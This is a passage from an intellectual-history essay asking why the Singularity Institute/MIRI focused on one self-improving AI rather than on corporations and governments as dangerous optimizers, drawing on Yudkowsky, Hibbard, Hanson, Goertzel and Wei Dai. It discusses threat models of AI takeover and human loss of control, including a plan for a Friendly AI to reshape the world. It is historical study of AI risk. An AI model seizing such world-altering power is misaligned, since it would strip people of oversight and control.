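Outsiders soon raised the subject of institutions. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the Institute neglected politics. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organizations. These organizations would give the AIs their own values, which meant profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement, working through government regulation, could make these organizations protect everyone else. He quoted the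 Institute's prediction that any regulations Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The Institute begins, aiming to speed up smarter-than-human AI |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* |
| Late 2002 | Yudkowsky applies the idea of optimization to his own design |
| May 2003 | Hibbard's critique |
| January 2004 | Metzger's email about companies and selection |
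| May 2004 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| August 2006 | Draft of the risk chapter |
| November 2007 | Yudkowsky's post on selection among firms |
| October to December 2008 | Yudkowsky's full account of the measure in bits, then the debate with Hanson |
| Mid-2010s | Arbital's page on corporations |

The focus on one AI is therefore older than the general concept. In between, the Institute went from seeing that AI as a saviour to seeing it as a possible killer, but it still focused on a single AI. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explains that its founders first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and dates the change of direction to around 2003.

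Yudkowsky left institutions out even though others must have mentioned them to him. In the draft of his risk chapter, he thanks Hanson, Hibbard and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for their comments (Yudkowsky 2006).

### Did the concept work as a filter?

Perhaps Yudkowsky compared many optimizers and found that only a self-improving AI was both powerful and fast enough to threaten everyone. Some of his posts look like parts of such a comparison. In 2007 he argued that selection contributes very little to the design of firms. In June 2008 he compared natural selection, human brains and AI by how far each could improve itself.

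But he had settled on his subject before he published either post. By 2006 he was already describing the task as choosing one powerful process to bring into existence. Nobody at the Institute seems to have estimated, even roughly, how a government or an economy would score.

Power alone wouldn't have ruled out the other cases, since governments with nuclear weapons can already kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. Speed rules out more of them, but only if the harm has to be quick. Gradually losing control of institutions over forty years would still be a serious harm if people couldn't get that control back.

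The filter therefore gives a good reason to treat a fast, self-improving AI as the worst case, particularly compared with institutions staffed by people. But it doesn't explain why the Institute was already writing about that case before it had the filter.

### Does the measure need an agent?

Another possibility is that the concept favoured agents from the start. The measure needs one preference ordering, which a single mind with settled goals can supply more easily than a crowd. A system that goes in circles scores zero. Yudkowsky noted in October 2008 that an economy has no central ordering.

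Arbital later makes a related point about coherence theorems. According to these mathematical results, anyone who avoids certain self-defeating patterns of choice will behave like an expected utility maximizer. Arbital notes that corporations don't meet the theorems' conditions, but neither do the people in them. Inconsistency therefore doesn't distinguish a company from its chief executive.

Yudkowsky's own account of the discovery also counts against this explanation. He says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that picturing a physical process that narrows its own future was an advance "over and above the notion of an agent trying to achieve its goals". The 2006 chapter defines an optimization process as a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces", which doesn't mention an agent. (Both statements come years after the event, so they are better evidence of what he meant by the term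 than of how he arrived at it.)

In 2004, Yudkowsky even had terms for describing groups with inconsistent wishes. "Muddle" meant self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Spread" meant wishes that nobody could predict. The AI he proposed would assess both across all of humankind and act on whatever agreement remained. One could try to describe a parliament or a company in the same way, as a system with strong preferences about some things and a muddle about others, but Yudkowsky used these ideas to decide what one machine should do for humanity.

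The requirement for an ordering makes both institutions and people awkward to score. It may have discouraged a closer look at institutions after 2008, but it can't be why the 2001 design was for an AI.

### Did expected utility theory supply the picture?

Expected utility theory clearly influenced how Yudkowsky imagined the dangerous machine, which had a model of the world and a separate utility function. But the theory explains why he described an agent better than why he described only one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard axioms in the 1940s, in a book about games with several players, and economists have long used the same mathematics to describe whole industries of competing firms. Someone starting from the theory could just as easily have written about a thousand maximizers bargaining with one another.

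The theory also does not require each maximizer to be a single brain. Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about this indirectly. One said that expected utility was a powerful framework for modelling all intelligent agents, including humans. Another replied that, like everyday talk about beliefs and desires, it fails when you need to know how the agent works inside. A third compared this to complaining that microeconomics fails at the level of cells, which it was never meant to explain. By the same argument, one could describe a firm as a maximizer without describing the people in it, provided the description made good predictions.

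The dates don't fit very well either. *Creating Friendly AI* came out before the insight Yudkowsky describes, and in June 2004 he was still telling a mailing list that he wanted something more general than an expected utility maximizer. Roko's doubts about whether minds tend to become maximizers would also have applied to a world full of AIs. The theory seems to have influenced how the imagined AI was designed more than the decision to focus on a single AI.

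### A plan to build one AI

The best-supported explanation is that the Institute intended to build an AI and worried about getting it wrong. Its tax filings gave building an AI as its mission. The 2004 text still assumed that one project would launch the AI before anybody else. Yudkowsky compares the last step, choosing something good for the AI to do, to a revolution. He writes that most successful revolutions fail at being nice and go on to "wreak havoc".

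*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is the most direct evidence. Looking back at his early plan, Yudkowsky says he "had proposed and intended to build the gun" and fire it at his own head. He had treated the future as indestructible, much as a teenager without a seat belt doesn't quite believe in car accidents. He decided he had to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to write code.

He also writes that AI researchers often told him a less careful project would win if they delayed their work for safety. He thought losing a race felt real to them in a way that killing six billion people by mistake did not. When he understood the danger himself, he writes, "My gaze shook free of rivals". This shift seems psychologically plausible, and it was probably good discipline for somebody planning to build an AI. But competition between projects can also lead careful people to produce a disaster that none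 of them wants.

Readers noticed the problem. A commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, answered that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so if the Institute insisted on finishing the safety work first, somebody else would probably build one before it did.

The risk chapter gives a practical reason to concentrate on one project. Yudkowsky divides strategies into those that a small group can carry out, those that need most people to cooperate, and those that need everybody. He argues that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing world politics. If the first AI past some threshold determines the outcome, a small group needs to get Friendly AI right only once. Reforming the economy would have needed at least a majority, so a very small nonprofit had an obvious reason to prefer a problem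 it might be able to solve itself.

Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) revisits old arguments with Yudkowsky about the Institute's plan to build Friendly AI, a plan Dai had opposed since 2004. Dai argues that the plan would have been bad even if the technical problem had been easy. In Dai's view, a small team working quickly and in secret couldn't have found every hidden flaw, and success would have given a small group world-changing power that most people would never have trusted it with.

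Participants in the discussion disagreed about how far this was the plan. One quoted a video, posted by 2011, in which Yudkowsky says of building a Friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, remembered a plan to make technical progress, build up a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Dai had first written that the plan was for a Friendly AI to "take over the world", but softened this to "world-altering" after objections. A third participant thought that around 2016 MIRI had switched to another plan centred on a single AI, a more limited one that would stabilize the world while people worked out what to do next.

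A fourth recalled suggesting at MIRI that an AI could make billions of dollars, and being told that it would have to do something much bigger "to fix the game board". Something as powerful as a rich company was apparently too weak to count as a solution, so it would have been easy to conclude that it was also too weak to count as a threat.

The Institute's plan for what to build can only partly explain its focus on a single AI, because it inherited the picture of a machine that improves on its own design. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good had already described an ultraintelligent machine that designs still better machines, and Yudkowsky and colleagues credit him with the term "intelligence explosion".

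The focus also outlasted MIRI's plan to build the AI itself. MIRI now puts its effort into persuading governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, which it calls "the only reasonable response". It once considered government regulation unworkable, and now governments are its main hope. Yet the danger it describes is still that people will lose control of AI smarter than they are. If fear of its own project had been the only reason for the focus, one might have expected the focus to weaken once MIRI gave that project up. It may have continued out of habit, but MIRI's writers also think the argument applies to whoever builds the machine.

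Unlike the other explanations, the plan still explains why the question was what goal to choose for one machine in advance. A designer needs to know that. A regulator, or a citizen who isn't building a machine, would more naturally ask who owns the machines and what happens when they compete.

### Did the founders' backgrounds matter?

Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that Yudkowsky never attended college and finds in his writing "the arrogance of the autodidact". Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says he had been involved with the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. One might speculate that Yudkowsky looked for danger in programs because he was a self-taught programmer, and that a trained social scientist would have looked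 for it in institutions.

Professional background seems to explain these views only in part. The biographical notes in Hanson and Yudkowsky describe Hanson as an economics professor and Yudkowsky as a researcher on recursive self-improvement, and in the 2008 debate they defended the views one would expect. But Hanson had worked in AI research for about nine years before he became an economist, and Hibbard, who put corporations and governments at the centre of the problem, was a computer scientist. The Extropians, who were part of Yudkowsky's background, listed "spontaneous order" among their principles, meaning order that arises without central control, as in a market. This gave him plenty of exposure to the idea of a distributed system that achieves things nobody planned. It may also have disposed him to think of markets as helpful, though this is speculation.

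A few biographies can't settle the question, because the same people also differed in what they were trying to do. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI, whereas Hibbard wanted the public to regulate it. Better evidence could come from:

- drafts or letters in which the founders considered institutions as dangerous optimizers and gave their reasons for leaving them out;
- a comparison of many early writers on AI risk, sorted by training and by what they planned to do, using work they wrote before they had read one another;
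- cases in which somebody learned economics or political science later and then changed their mind about how many systems to worry about.

In 2013, Yudkowsky said that open-source chess programs had moved him towards Hanson's view, which is a small example of the last kind. The programs were evidence about how programmers share work, and his response suggests that his background hadn't fixed his opinion permanently.

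Outside histories mostly record what the Institute published, who ran it and when it changed direction, and they don't contain this evidence. Even these details sometimes differ between accounts. Wikipedia dates the turn towards risk to 2005, about two years later than MIRI does. The claim that the founders' backgrounds steered their attention is plausible but largely untested.

### Can a late defence be sound?

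The detailed arguments against treating institutions as comparable dangers came after the focus on AI, so they did more to defend that focus than to create it. In 2010, Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he still hadn't found "a clear logical argument" for the Institute's belief that advanced AI would very probably destroy humanity unless somebody made it safe first. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but anyone who wanted such an argument had to construct it from scattered pieces.

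Yudkowsky himself warned against this order of work in the 2006 chapter, which calls it a serious error to begin with a conclusion and then search for neutral-looking reasoning that leads to it. His example is a magazine illustrator who has drawn a giant alien insect carrying off a woman. When somebody objects that an insect would prefer other insects, the illustrator replies, only to defend the picture, that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to like soft skin.

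Suppose a committed and clever defender will find a respectable-looking argument 90% of the time if the conclusion is true, and 60% of the time if it is false. If you started at even odds, merely hearing that such an argument exists should raise your confidence to 60%. You learn much more by checking the argument itself, and once you have, it matters less why somebody looked for it.

The late arguments that companies are too slow and can't redesign their employees' brains pass this check, because both limits applied to companies in 2001, before anybody at the Institute used them as arguments, and still apply to companies staffed by people today. Hanson was also free to attack the case for a single AI in public, which is a better safeguard than the defender's good intentions.

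Other parts of the defence depend on quantities that nobody knew. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky presented the returns on reinvesting intelligence as open questions that had received little attention. Those returns largely determine whether one system can outpace the rest of the world, so his confidence in a local explosion went beyond what he could demonstrate.

Starting with the conclusion can also affect which questions a defender asks. Arbital's page compares corporations made of people with a superintelligence because people had proposed that analogy and Yudkowsky wanted to answer it. The answer is good, but it relies on limits that change when AI replaces the staff. Someone who began with the general concept might have asked about that case sooner.
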